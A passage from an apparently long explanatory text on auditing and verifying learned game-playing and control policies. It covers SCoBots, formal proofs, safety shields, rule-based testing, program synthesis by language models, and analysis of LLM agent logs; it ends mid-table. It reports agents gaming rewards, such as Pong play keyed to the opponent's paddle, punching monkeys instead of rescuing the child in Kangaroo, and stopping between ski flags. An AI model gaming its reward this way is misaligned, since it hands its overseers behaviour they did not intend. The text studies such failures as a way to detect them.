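In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen, trying to hit a ball past each other. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents can win at Pong while following the wrong object.

Their readable agents, called SCoBots, choose actions in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second calculates relations between objects, such as vertical distance. A small neural network is trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions from this information, and VIPER then extracts a decision tree from the network. In the experiments, the object list came from the game's memory, so the tree's inputs were almost free of errors and had familiar names.

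The tree for Pong scored 17.2 on average, where 21 is perfect. Ordinary networks, trained separately on images of the screen, scored 16.4. The researchers traced one of the tree's decisions and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. This is an odd way to play, since a player has to meet the ball.

They then looked more closely at the opponent, which is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%, so an agent that lines up with the opponent is almost always lined up with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

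The researchers tested this explanation by changing the game without retraining the agents. In one version the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in the other it stops moving after it returns the ball. In the normal game, the tree scored 107 and the ordinary networks 105, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100. With the invisible opponent, both dropped to the level of random play. The paper shows the scores for the motionless opponent only in a plot, without exact numbers.

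To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, so the new tree could not refer to the opponent's paddle. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. In a separate experiment, they left the opponent in the list and gave agents an extra reward for keeping their paddles level with the ball. Those agents did not rely on the opponent either.

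### Reading, guessing and testing

The researchers could only form a suspicion from reading the tree. To confirm it, they had to work out why such a rule would win and, from that, where it would fail, then test both the tree and the ordinary networks on the altered game.

The last step matters because nobody had extracted the tree from those networks. The readable agent had revealed a coincidence in the game that any other agent trained on the same game might have learned to depend on. An auditor who finds such a coincidence can also test opaque networks for dependence on it, regardless of how closely the tree matches them.

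The two altered games also complement each other. A network that has always seen two paddles may play badly with one missing just because the screen looks unfamiliar. When the opponent stands still instead, both paddles stay on the screen, and the only change is that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball.

The choice of inputs could easily have hidden the problem. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for Atari Pong received only the movements of the ball and the player's own paddle, although its teacher saw the whole screen. If that teacher was following the opponent, the tree could not have represented that. VIPER would have approximated the same actions with tests on the ball, and the resulting rule would have looked sensible to a reader.

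Even with the right inputs, a reader needs to know what the agent is for. Following the opponent's paddle wins against this opponent, so it is a fault only if someone wants the agent to play well against others. The need for outside knowledge is clearer in a second game, Kangaroo, where the agents earned high scores by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys for points. The researchers learned from the game's documentation that the kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her child, a goal they could not have inferred from the tree or the score. After they added a reward for progress toward the child, the agent completed the level.

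### What importance maps showed

Before hiding the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues also examined the ordinary networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope from a competent player. These maps show where the relevant information is but not how the network uses it, so they did not reveal that the networks could not play without seeing the opponent.

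An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), had interpreted its maps quite differently. The researchers made the maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the network's action scores changed. Their Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps did not support this explanation. While the ball was approaching, blurring anything except the agent's own paddle, even the ball, had little effect on the scores.

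Greydanus and colleagues attributed this to the game being deterministic. If the ball and the opponent always respond the same way, an agent can carry out a precise series of moves it has learned and needs little information from each frame. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent.

The later discovery suggests another explanation, that the 2018 agent inferred the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The 2018 maps are some evidence against this, because they showed little attention to that paddle either. But if two objects carry the same information, blurring one leaves the other visible, so a test that blurs one patch at a time may miss a dependence on both. The 2018 agent also had a memory of earlier frames, unlike the networks in the later study. Making the opponent stand still, or adding some randomness to its movements, would help separate these explanations.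 Without such a test, the 2018 account remains a plausible guess about what a map shows.

The same study includes a rare test of whether such evidence helps people recognize a bad rule. The researchers trained two networks to imitate an expert player of the game Breakout. One network's screen had extra pixels at the top that gave away the expert's most likely action, much like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example. The other's extra pixels were random. Both networks played at least as well as a human, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. They showed 31 students videos of the two and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the network with random pixels, which had to rely on the game itself, was 35.5% without importance maps and 58.1% with them. Even with the maps, about four in ten students did not choose correctly, although the bad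 rule was far cruder than the one in Pong.

### Proving that a program never loses

Formal verification replaces the reader's judgment of a program with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. In the corridor, a computer can produce this proof by checking all 100 states. Bastani and colleagues verified a decision tree that VIPER had extracted from a network for a toy version of Pong, which has infinitely many states.

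In this version, the ball bounces without losing speed around a box 30 units wide and 20 high. The agent moves a paddle along the bottom and loses if the ball reaches the bottom where the paddle isn't. The paddle extends 4 units to either side of its center. Five numbers describe a state: the ball's two coordinates, the two components of its velocity and the paddle's position.

A ball at (15, 12) that moves 1 unit right and 2 down per step reaches the bottom after six steps, at position 21. The paddle's center must then be between 17 and 25. Playing this game out would test a single starting state. The proof has to cover every possible start, and it also has to cover a game that never ends. It works as follows:

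1. **Shorten the game.** If a ball that starts in the upper half of the box always gets back to the upper half, the agent never loses, because the same argument then applies again from there. The researchers assume that the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step. A trip down the box and back covers at most 40 units, so it is enough to examine 40 steps.
2. **Describe each step with linear formulas.** In free flight, the ball's new position is its old position plus its velocity. At a wall, one velocity changes sign. Each leaf of the tree moves the paddle in a fixed way. The possible states therefore divide into regions, and within each region a linear formula gives the next state. Such a system is piecewise linear.
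3. **Write down what a violation would be.** It is a sequence of states in which the ball starts in the upper half, every state follows from the one before by the formulas, and none of the next 40 states is in the upper half.
4. **Give these conditions to a constraint solver.** The solver, called Z3, treats the numbers in every state as unknowns. If it finds values that satisfy all the conditions, they describe a game in which the requirement fails. If it establishes that no such values exist, the requirement holds for every start in the upper half.

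The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, each lasting the maximum 250 steps. Z3 nevertheless found a violation. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

The researchers found two ways to repair this. In the first, they examined the losing game, found a region of states where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. In the second, they left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle by one unit. After each repair they reran the solver, which proved that no violations remained. Every run took just under five seconds.

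The original network did not have this flaw, so the proof attempt had exposed a fault in the translation. Verification should find such faults for someone who plans to deploy the tree, but for an auditor of the network this one is a false alarm. Repairing the tree does not reassure the auditor about the network either. Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the network loses from some other starting state.

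### The specification and the model of the world

A proof about a policy depends on the program, a specification, and a model of how the world responds to the program's actions. For example, the second repair changed the game, not the tree, so the resulting proof would not apply to a machine with the original paddle.

For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the ball and the opponent move, so they could not prove that their tree never loses. Instead, they checked how far the inputs can change before the tree's action changes, a weaker property that needs no model. A policy that is robust in this sense does not react to small measurement errors. But a policy can also be robust because it follows the wrong rule. In the corridor, Program B, which walks to the wall, never changes its action however far the coin moves.

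The models used in proofs are also simplified. For a cart that balances a pole while moving to the right, the same researchers proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics that is good only while the pole is nearly upright. In a related task, where the cart did not have to move to the right, both the network and the tree achieved the maximum reward of 200, but neither was stable in the control-theory sense of settling at its target. The reward required only that the pole not fall, so the researchers could detect the instability only by checking the policies against a specification from outside the training process.

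More worryingly, the model may contain the same coincidence as the training data. If engineers modeled Pong with an opponent whose paddle is always level with the ball, a solver could prove that an agent copying the opponent's height never misses. The proof would be correct for that model but would not apply to an opponent that stands still.

Specifications can also go wrong through their wording. For a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted an agent that passes between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and the researchers had to add another reward for speed. A reward is not a formal specification, but someone who specified that "the skier is always close to the flags" and proved that the agent complied would have approved the same useless behavior.

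An auditor can check some useful properties without a model of the world, because they concern only the program's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor could use a solver to find where moving the ball changes the Pong tree's action while both paddles stay fixed. The result is certain, but the auditor still has to decide whether the action *should* depend on the ball.

### Shields: a proven program beside the network

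A proof about an extracted program does not cover the network, so Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) run both in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. The network normally controls the system, and a verified program takes over whenever the network's action would lead outside a region where the program is provably safe. The program and the region together form a shield.

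One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. With η for its angle from upright and ω for its angular velocity, the program that they extracted from the network sets the control action to

−12.05η − 5.87ω,

so it pushes against both the lean and the movement. To prove that this is safe, a solver searches for a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
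- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- When the program is in control, E never increases from one step to the next.

The safe region is the set of states where E is zero or negative. Every run starts inside it, it contains no unsafe states, and the program can never leave it because leaving would require E to increase. If the solver finds no suitable function that covers all the starting states, the method tries a smaller group of them and then synthesizes more programs for the rest. The final program has one branch for each group.

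At each step, the shield applies a short rule:

```
predicted = model(state, network_action)
if E(predicted) <= 0:
    use network_action
else:
    use program_action
```

Safety therefore does not depend on how closely the program matches the network. The pair would remain in the safe region even if the program disagreed with the network in every state. A bad match reduces performance, since a more cautious program may interfere unnecessarily.

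Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks, the network never violated the safety condition and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the networks failed between 8 and 371 times without a shield, and the shields prevented every failure. The table shows four of these tasks. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle, so lower is better.

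| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions | Network with shield | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The program alone would also have been safe, but slower, in some cases by a factor of more than two, which is the reason to keep the network. The oscillator's network was troublesome. The shield intervened in about 2% of all steps and added 21% to the running time, and about a quarter of its interventions were unnecessary.

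The rule's first line uses a model to predict the next state, so a shield is only as reliable as that model. When the researchers made the pole on the cart 15 centimeters longer, they synthesized a new shield to match. This took 239 seconds, whereas training the network had taken at least 1,500. Without a shield, the network failed three times in the changed environment. The new shield prevented all three failures by intervening eight times. The method can also allow for disturbances, such as an unexpected curve in the road, if someone can state their maximum size in advance.

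Shields prevent only the dangers in their specification, not other unintended behavior. A shield that keeps the walker inside the corridor would never interrupt a network that has learned Program B. A shield that keeps the walker from passing the coin would stop that network in the right place, but only someone who already knew that the coin mattered would write that condition.

### Searching for weaknesses with an agent's own rules

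Testers can sometimes do without a complete specification if they know how correct behavior in one situation relates to correct behavior in another. An agent in a maze should treat a wall to the east as it treats a wall to the north, whatever the right treatment is. Software engineers call this a metamorphic relation, and Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci (2026), in *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, combine such relations with rules learned from a trained agent. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, give the details of the method:

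1. Run the agent for 600 episodes and record its states and actions.
2. Learn short rules about what the agent does or avoids, favoring the inputs that most affect its choices. Keep only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.
3. Generalize each rule with a relation that the tester supplies, such as a rotation by 90 degrees.
4. Let the agent play again while a monitor enforces the generalized rules. If the return rises significantly, the agent had a weakness.

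In one Pac-Man level, the method learned the rule that the agent does not go north when there is a wall and no food to the north. Enforcing the same rule for the other three directions increased the return. The agent had apparently learned to avoid bumping into walls in one direction without fully extending this to the others. A tester can therefore see from the rule what the agent failed to generalize, not just that it is imperfect.

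Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that about 15% of the learned rules exposed a weakness in Pac-Man. In the 2025 experiments, the share ranged from 8% to 16% across six Pac-Man levels, while blocking or forcing random actions revealed a weakness in at most 2% of attempts. In five driving tasks, the method's rules exposed weaknesses in 5% to 16% of evaluations, but randomly generated rules did better in three of the five. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not have suited those tasks, or that the agents had generalized well and had other kinds of faults.

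Enforcing the best combination of rules also improved the agents. On one highway task, it raised the average return from 48 to 194, while training for twice as long raised it only to 74. *DreamTest* (October 2026) uses a learned model of the environment, rather than rules, to predict which starting configurations an agent will fail on.

The rule-based method uses return to decide whether a generalized rule is an improvement, which limits what it can find. Applied to the Pong agent, it might learn "move up if the opponent's paddle is higher" and generalize it to "move down if the opponent's paddle is lower". The agent already does both, so enforcing the rules would change nothing and the method would report no weakness. A person reading the first rule might still wonder why it depends on the opponent. So for an auditor, the list of learned rules may be as useful as the automatic test that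 follows.

### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

Proofs about software now take far less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind had previously required years of expert effort. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because they are checked by a proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

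These proofs have the same parts as the one for toy Pong. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specification is that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The model of the world describes a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. The guarantee covers inputs smaller than 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the places where existing automatic tests feed data into the libraries.

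Both ingredients are much easier to obtain here than for a learned policy. Almost nobody wants software to crash, so one specification works for 123 libraries with entirely different purposes. Engineers also build processors to follow a written description, whereas no comparable description exists of how pedestrians respond to a car.

Nearly any decision tree could be proved not to crash, including the one that followed the opponent's paddle. Proving that a tree behaves as intended requires a specification of what the demonstrator wanted. A language model could propose one, but it would be a guess, and if it was wrong, even a correct proof would certify a program that lacks the intended behavior.

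Proofs that take little effort can still help an auditor work out a specification that nobody has written yet. The auditor could have a language model propose dozens of properties and use a solver to separate those the program always satisfies from those it sometimes violates. Each violation comes with a concrete example that the auditor can ask the demonstrator about, much as a synthesizer queries the demonstrator when several programs fit the demonstrations.

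## Scale: perception, large tasks and language-model agents

An audit's fourth premise is that the program's named inputs measure what their names describe. In a real corridor, a detector would have to work out the coin's position from a camera image. If the detector is a neural network, part of the policy stays opaque however clear the program is. Scaling up is also difficult because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length and with the number of inputs.

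### A detector that responds to the wall

A detector trained only on pictures with the coin at cell 9 may report the position of the end wall instead. Suppose the right-hand end wall is red, the left-hand one is white, and the detector reports the cell next to the red wall. The table shows where Program A, which walks to the coin, ends up when a tester moves the coin and swaps the colors of the walls, with the walker starting at cell 2:

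| Coin | Red wall | Reported `coin` | Where the walker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 9 | Right | 9 | Cell 9, on the coin |
| Cell 4 | Right | 9 | Cell 9, past the coin |
| Cell 9 | Left | 0 | Cell 0 |
| Cell 4 | Left | 0 | Cell 0 |

The whole system behaves exactly like Program B, which walks right to the wall, when the red wall is on the right. If the colors are swapped, the system walks left, which Program B never does. The system's actual rule is "walk to the red wall", and neither program refers to color.

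The program an auditor extracts from this system depends on which inputs they use. If they feed every possible report into the part after the detector and fit a program to the resulting actions, they get A. If they move the real coin, leave the walls alone and record the coin's true position, they get B. Each program matches its own data perfectly, but only B reveals that the walker ignores the coin. A computer can prove that A always comes to rest at `coin`, but this doesn't reveal the problem either, because the proof remains correct when `coin` is the position of a wall.

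A separate detector helps with testing because it has a simple specification, which is to report the cell that contains the coin. A tester who puts the coin in each of the ten cells will find that this detector is right for only one of them. But nobody can test every picture. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of just 20 × 20 pixels, or about 10¹²⁰, so the tester has to choose what to vary and may not think of the color of the walls.

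### Detectors written as code

Much of the research on programs that play Atari games avoids this problem by supplying information about objects directly. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* gave its policies lists of objects instead of pictures. The programs in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) receive each object's coordinates, size and velocity. Readers can check how such a program uses a ball's position, for example, but the program doesn't have to locate the ball in an image.

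Another option is to write the detector as ordinary code. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) used a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises programs, to develop game-playing policies without training any network. For Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, the agent first wrote a controller that read positions from the game's memory. It then replaced the memory reads with rules that find the paddle, ball and bricks by color. This image-only version reached the maximum score of 864 within seven more episodes.

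A coded detector would have exposed the fault in the corridor, because a reader would see that it searches for red. But such detectors depend on objects having a predictable appearance. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a 153-line program that plays a tile-merging game from screenshots by sampling colors at fixed points, so it works with only one rendering of the game. Weng cannot imagine a coding agent using Python without a neural network to solve ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. Nobody has proved this impossible, but a car that must recognize pedestrians will probably need a neural detector for now.

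### How fast the number of programs grows

A search over programs can quickly become unmanageable, even in Karel, a small teaching language for a robot on a grid. Karel has five actions, such as `move` and `turnLeft`, and five yes-or-no tests, such as `frontIsClear` (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*). A program can also negate each test, which makes ten conditions.

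To keep the count simple, leave out Karel's other constructions and build programs only from actions, `if` and `while`. Let the length of a program be the number of these pieces, and let P(n) be the number of programs of length n. Then P(1) = 5, and for longer programs

P(n) = 5P(n − 1) + 20[P(n − 1) + ∑ P(k)P(n − 1 − k)], with k running from 1 to n − 2.

The first term counts programs that begin with an action. The other programs begin with `if` or `while` and one of ten conditions, which gives 20 choices. The body of that `if` or `while` either fills the rest of the program or has k pieces and is followed by other statements.

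| Length | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 125 |
| 3 | 3,625 |
| 4 | 115,625 |
| 5 | 3,928,125 |
| 10 | about 286 trillion |

A computer that tested a million programs per second would need about nine years to test just the programs of length 10. For much longer programs, each extra piece multiplies the number of possible programs by nearly 45.

Extra inputs add choices at every test in a decision tree. If each test compares one of d inputs with one of k thresholds, there are (dk)ᵐ ways to fill in a tree of fixed shape with m tests. Going from 20 inputs to 180 multiplies this number by 9ᵐ, or about 3.5 billion for ten tests.

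*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* repeats an earlier survey's argument that readable policies are hard to compute for tasks with many inputs, because computing them resembles program synthesis, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

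This claim concerns the hardest cases of program synthesis, and the survey extends it to readable policies by analogy, without proof. It does not imply that any particular task is hard, that an approximate solution is hard to find, or that no short program exists. For example, in the corridor, a search finds Program A in moments.

### Pong and Seaquest

In the same study, the researchers interpret their own experiments as support for the argument. The distilled policies were small, with at most 128 nodes in a tree, and a task counted as solved if a policy's return reached a set threshold. Some policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers, and half-cheetah, the simulated running robot, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180.

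The small policies performed poorly on Seaquest, a large task, but this does not show that finding a good program for it is computationally hard. The researchers used fast, standard fitting methods and limited the size of each policy in advance, so a larger program or a different search might have succeeded. Seaquest also differs from Pong in other ways, such as having 18 possible actions rather than six. The small neural networks failed too, so the readable notation cannot be the whole explanation.

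### What language models have changed

A language model can write candidate programs directly, as it does in ROTE, so a search need not work through millions of them. Krishnan and colleagues tested a specialized version of this idea by training a transformer on 50,000 Karel programs and using it to write new ones for six tasks. They considered between 28 and 63 different programs per task, compared with between 295 and 30,278 for LEAPS, an earlier method. The transformer's best programs matched or beat those of LEAPS on five tasks and did worse on the sixth. Some tasks remained difficult, such as cleaning a house, where the best program scored 0.23 out of a possible 1.1.

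For chess, the same researchers used logic programming instead. Their system learned from 1,297 moves by beginners and produced Prolog rules built from relations such as which piece attacks which square. The rules imitated the beginners better than random play did, as judged by a strong chess engine, but random play is a weak baseline. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the chess rules or the Karel programs.

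Language models are less reliable at choosing exact numbers, so Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, left that job to a numerical optimizer. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model sees two of the best programs so far and writes improved versions.
2. Software replaces every number in a new program with an adjustable parameter.
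3. The optimizer tries 100 settings of these parameters in a simulator and keeps the best.
4. The program joins the collection from which the next prompts are drawn.

The researchers compared this with the same search without steps 2 and 3. Each task lasted 1,000 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step:

| Task | State dimension | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 533 | 591 |
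| Ball in a cup | 8 | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 18 | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 36 | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot | 36 | 34 | 153 |

Tuning produced the largest relative gains on the tasks with the most inputs. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, so the untuned results are weak evidence about current models.

All five programs have fewer than 35 lines, but the one for catching a ball in a cup shows how misleading short code can be. It includes these lines:

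```python
ball_pos = obs[:3]
cup_pos = obs[3:]
if abs(ball_pos[0] - cup_pos[0]) > -12.071:
    action[0] += (cup_pos[0] - ball_pos[0]) * -5.66
```

The `if` condition always holds because an absolute value is never below zero, so the program makes no decision there. The input names are also wrong. The task is two-dimensional, but the program treats three of the eight inputs as the ball's position and the other five as the cup's. The language model generated these names, and the reward didn't depend on them, so the search didn't correct them. A reader who trusted the names would misunderstand the policy even if the detector worked correctly.

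With newer models, coding agents have written programs for much larger sets of tasks. Weng used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 on 57 Atari games, including Seaquest. Its median score was 83% of the human baseline, counting the better of two kinds of input for each game. Two implementations of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had medians of 80% and 98%. Earlier, Nie and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on eight games and reached a median of 44%.

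These programs can be long and intricate. In Kuang, Rong and colleagues' *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a Pong program grew from 49 lines to 131 as it improved to a perfect score, and the number of independent paths through it rose from 2 to 16. But Weng argues that a 500-line program with clear modules and good tests may be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another.

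A program can also be short because it plans its actions when it runs instead of spelling them out. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that a language model prompted for Python policies sometimes wrote simple controllers and sometimes programs that plan, for example by calculating the value of every state. A reader can see what a planning program is written to maximize but may have to run it to learn what it will do.

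Most of these systems, like DiPRL, learn from reward and do not explain an existing policy. Their programs may also contain rules that work only in the training conditions. Weng's agent scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of correct moves. It followed a fixed route of 86 steps and hardly responded to the screen, though a reader can see this in the code.

### Reading the logs of language-model agents

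An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, such as a shell command, an edit to a file or a call to another tool. Nobody can list all its possible states and actions, and the transformers that researchers have decompiled into code are far smaller than the models behind such agents. Some researchers therefore work from logs, first sorting the commands and responses into categories. These categories carry the same risk as the coin detector.

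*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) inferred state machines from the logs of an agent that tests computer security. The agent tried to gain administrator rights 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. A language model proposed categories for the agent's actions and the machine's responses, merged similar categories and labeled every step. A learning algorithm then arranged the labeled runs in a tree, merged points from which the runs continued in similar ways, and calculated how often each step followed another. The result is a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

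On one machine, the chain shows that in 30% of cases the agent used a misconfigured permission immediately after discovering it. In the rest, it explored further first. This habit is hard to see in a single log, but the percentage is uncertain. If each of the 20 runs reached this point once, 30% is six runs, and the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 54%.

The researchers tested the chains by using them to guide weaker models. One small model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts on its own and in 23 of 60 when software followed the chain and suggested one step at a time. This shows that the chains contain useful information about how to attack these machines, but not that they describe the original agent accurately, since a chain with a better strategy than the agent's would have helped at least as much. The software also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, which may account for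 some of the improvement.

So far, ATLAS describes past runs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to use the chains to monitor agents for unexpected behavior and to study whether people find them understandable. They can already shorten a chain for readers, in one case from 57 states to 7, but this can hide important steps. On another machine, shortening merged the reading of an important file into a block of general exploration.

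Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, tested predictions about new runs. The study covers ten coding agents, most built on models from 2024 and 2025, that tried to fix software bugs. It represents each run as a sequence of actions such as `read_file`, `edit` and `run_test`, and combines actions that often occur together into larger units. A classifier that saw only these patterns identified which agent produced an unseen run 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

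Predicting the next action was harder. The table shows the accuracy for four of the agents:

| Agent | Baseline | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless with Claude 3.5, mostly fixed steps | 31% | 82% |
| Moatless with DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 73% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 | 18% | 50% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 | 51% | 61% |

The patterns help predict future behavior, but for agents that choose their own steps, many predictions are still wrong. Like ROTE's predictions of which tool a household agent would use, these predictions cover only the type of action, not its effect. An auditor who correctly predicts an edit still doesn't know whether it will repair the software or damage it.

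The sequences are more useful for searching past runs. An auditor can search for every run in which an agent submitted its work without running a test, and Oderinwale's software finds exactly the runs that match. Its perfect score in a comparison with language models is not independent evidence of accuracy, because the study used the software's own matches as the correct answers.

A search is also limited by the accuracy of its categories. The logs record a test soon after an edit in 0% of Claude 4's runs, yet the agent solved 59% of the tasks, more than any other agent in the comparison. It spent much of its time in the shell, so it may have run tests there that were not labeled `run_test`. An auditor who relied on that label alone could conclude that the agent never checks its work.

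### Scripts with neural calls

Some systems use logs to build a program that takes over from the agent. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn recurring computer tasks into scripts. Here is part of one that makes the background of every slide in a presentation blue:

```
execPython(SET_ALL_SLIDE_BGS)
click("File menu")
if stateSatisfies("menu shows Reload"):
    click("Reload")
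```

The first line runs ordinary code that changes the file. `click` passes a description and the current screen to a neural model, which selects where to click. `stateSatisfies` uses a model to answer a yes-or-no question about the screen.

To build a script, the system records an agent doing the task once and converts the recording into code. It then runs the script while other models look for mistakes. If the script fails, the agent continues from that point, and a coding model uses what the agent did to revise the script. The first version of the slide script changed only one slide because its command to select all slides had no effect. Two rounds of revision fixed this.

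Suh and colleagues counted a task as solved only if all three test runs succeeded. Across two sets of tasks and two models, the scripts' success rates were 3.6 to 15.8 percentage points higher than those of the agents they came from. The scripts also cost 15 to 217 times less per run, which gives organizations a reason to use them apart from readability.

The researchers also tested whether scripts work in new situations by building them from variations of a task and running them on the original, which the system had not used. When the variations changed details such as a date or file name, 55% of the scripts succeeded in all three runs. When the variations changed the starting state of the computer, 60% did.

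Long tasks were harder. On tasks that take skilled people more than an hour on average, the scripts fully solved 16.8% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 22.4% for the agent. The scripts averaged 970 lines, which made them hard to read.

### What the readable part can settle

A script like this is the policy that runs, so a reader can rely on its order of steps, loops and branches. In the example, the script changes the slides before it opens the File menu, and it tries to click "Reload" only if the model answers yes. The reader cannot tell from the code whether that answer is correct or where the click will land. A misplaced click could press a Delete button even if the script contains no command to delete a file.

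An auditor can still prove some properties by allowing for every possible output of the neural part. In the corridor, Program A never leaves cells 0 to 9 as long as the detector reports a number in that range, even if the report is always wrong or changes at every step. At cell 9, the program moves right only if `coin` is greater than 9, and at cell 0, it moves left only if `coin` is less than 0.

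Whether the walker stops on the coin does depend on the detector. The limit on disagreements between a program and a network also applies to detector errors, so if the detector has a 1% error rate per decision, the chance of any error in five decisions is at most 5%. This holds only if the error rate is for the pictures the walker will encounter. The detector that responds to the red wall makes no errors in the demonstrations but is wrong every time when the coin is at cell 4.

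Engineers can add another neural model to catch such errors, but they must also test that model. Suh and colleagues used neural models as checkers to decide whether each action should go ahead. They started scripts from unexpected states and identified 24 actions that a checker should have blocked. One checker allowed 17 of these actions. Another allowed only 6, but wrongly interrupted 9% to 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting.

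The readable part can also come before the neural one. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searches for a program that keeps a short summary of past events, which a language-model agent uses in place of its full history. An auditor can read the program to find out what the agent is able to remember. For example, the agent cannot use the coin's location later if the summary leaves it out. The auditor still has to test whether the agent uses the information in the summary as intended.

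## Programs compared with networks left opaque

An organization can check a learned policy without turning it into a program, by testing the network, examining its internal signals or proving things about it directly. But researchers have also had reason to prefer programs because, in several experiments, programs kept working in new situations where networks failed. If programs generalize better, they would make safer policies even if nobody read them.

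### The claim that programs generalize better

NDPS searches for racing programs that imitate a trained network. Verma and colleagues tested the networks and the programs on four tracks that neither had driven before. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on each one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometers. The programs also performed better with faulty sensors. When the readings for engine speed and track position dropped out half the time on the easier training track, the network crashed after 21 meters, while the program drove 1,976 meters.

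The programs had learned by imitating these networks, but an auditor who tested only the programs would have been wrong about the networks on all four tracks.

Two other systems led to similar claims. LEAPS, from 2021, trains a neural network to turn lists of numbers into programs for the Karel grid robot, then searches for the list whose program earns the most reward. Some programs it learned on small grids still worked on 100-by-100 grids. A 2020 method learned state machines that steer a car out of a parking space, and its developers tested them in tighter spaces than those used in training. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined these comparisons and found that simple changes to the networks' training removed much of the gap between the networks and the programs.

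### Racing with a more cautious reward

On the training tracks, the networks had been faster than the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed elsewhere because they had learned to drive too fast for sharper turns. The reward at each step was

βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|,

where v is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the center line. The original experiments used β = 1. The researchers trained new networks with β = 0.5.

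If the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to v(β − |d|). At d = 0.6, each extra unit of speed adds 0.4 to the original reward but subtracts 0.1 from the new one. Higher speed therefore increases the new reward only near the center line.

Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to finish it. Of those 13, 76% finished one unseen track and 69% finished the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four then finished both unseen tracks. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds:

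| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
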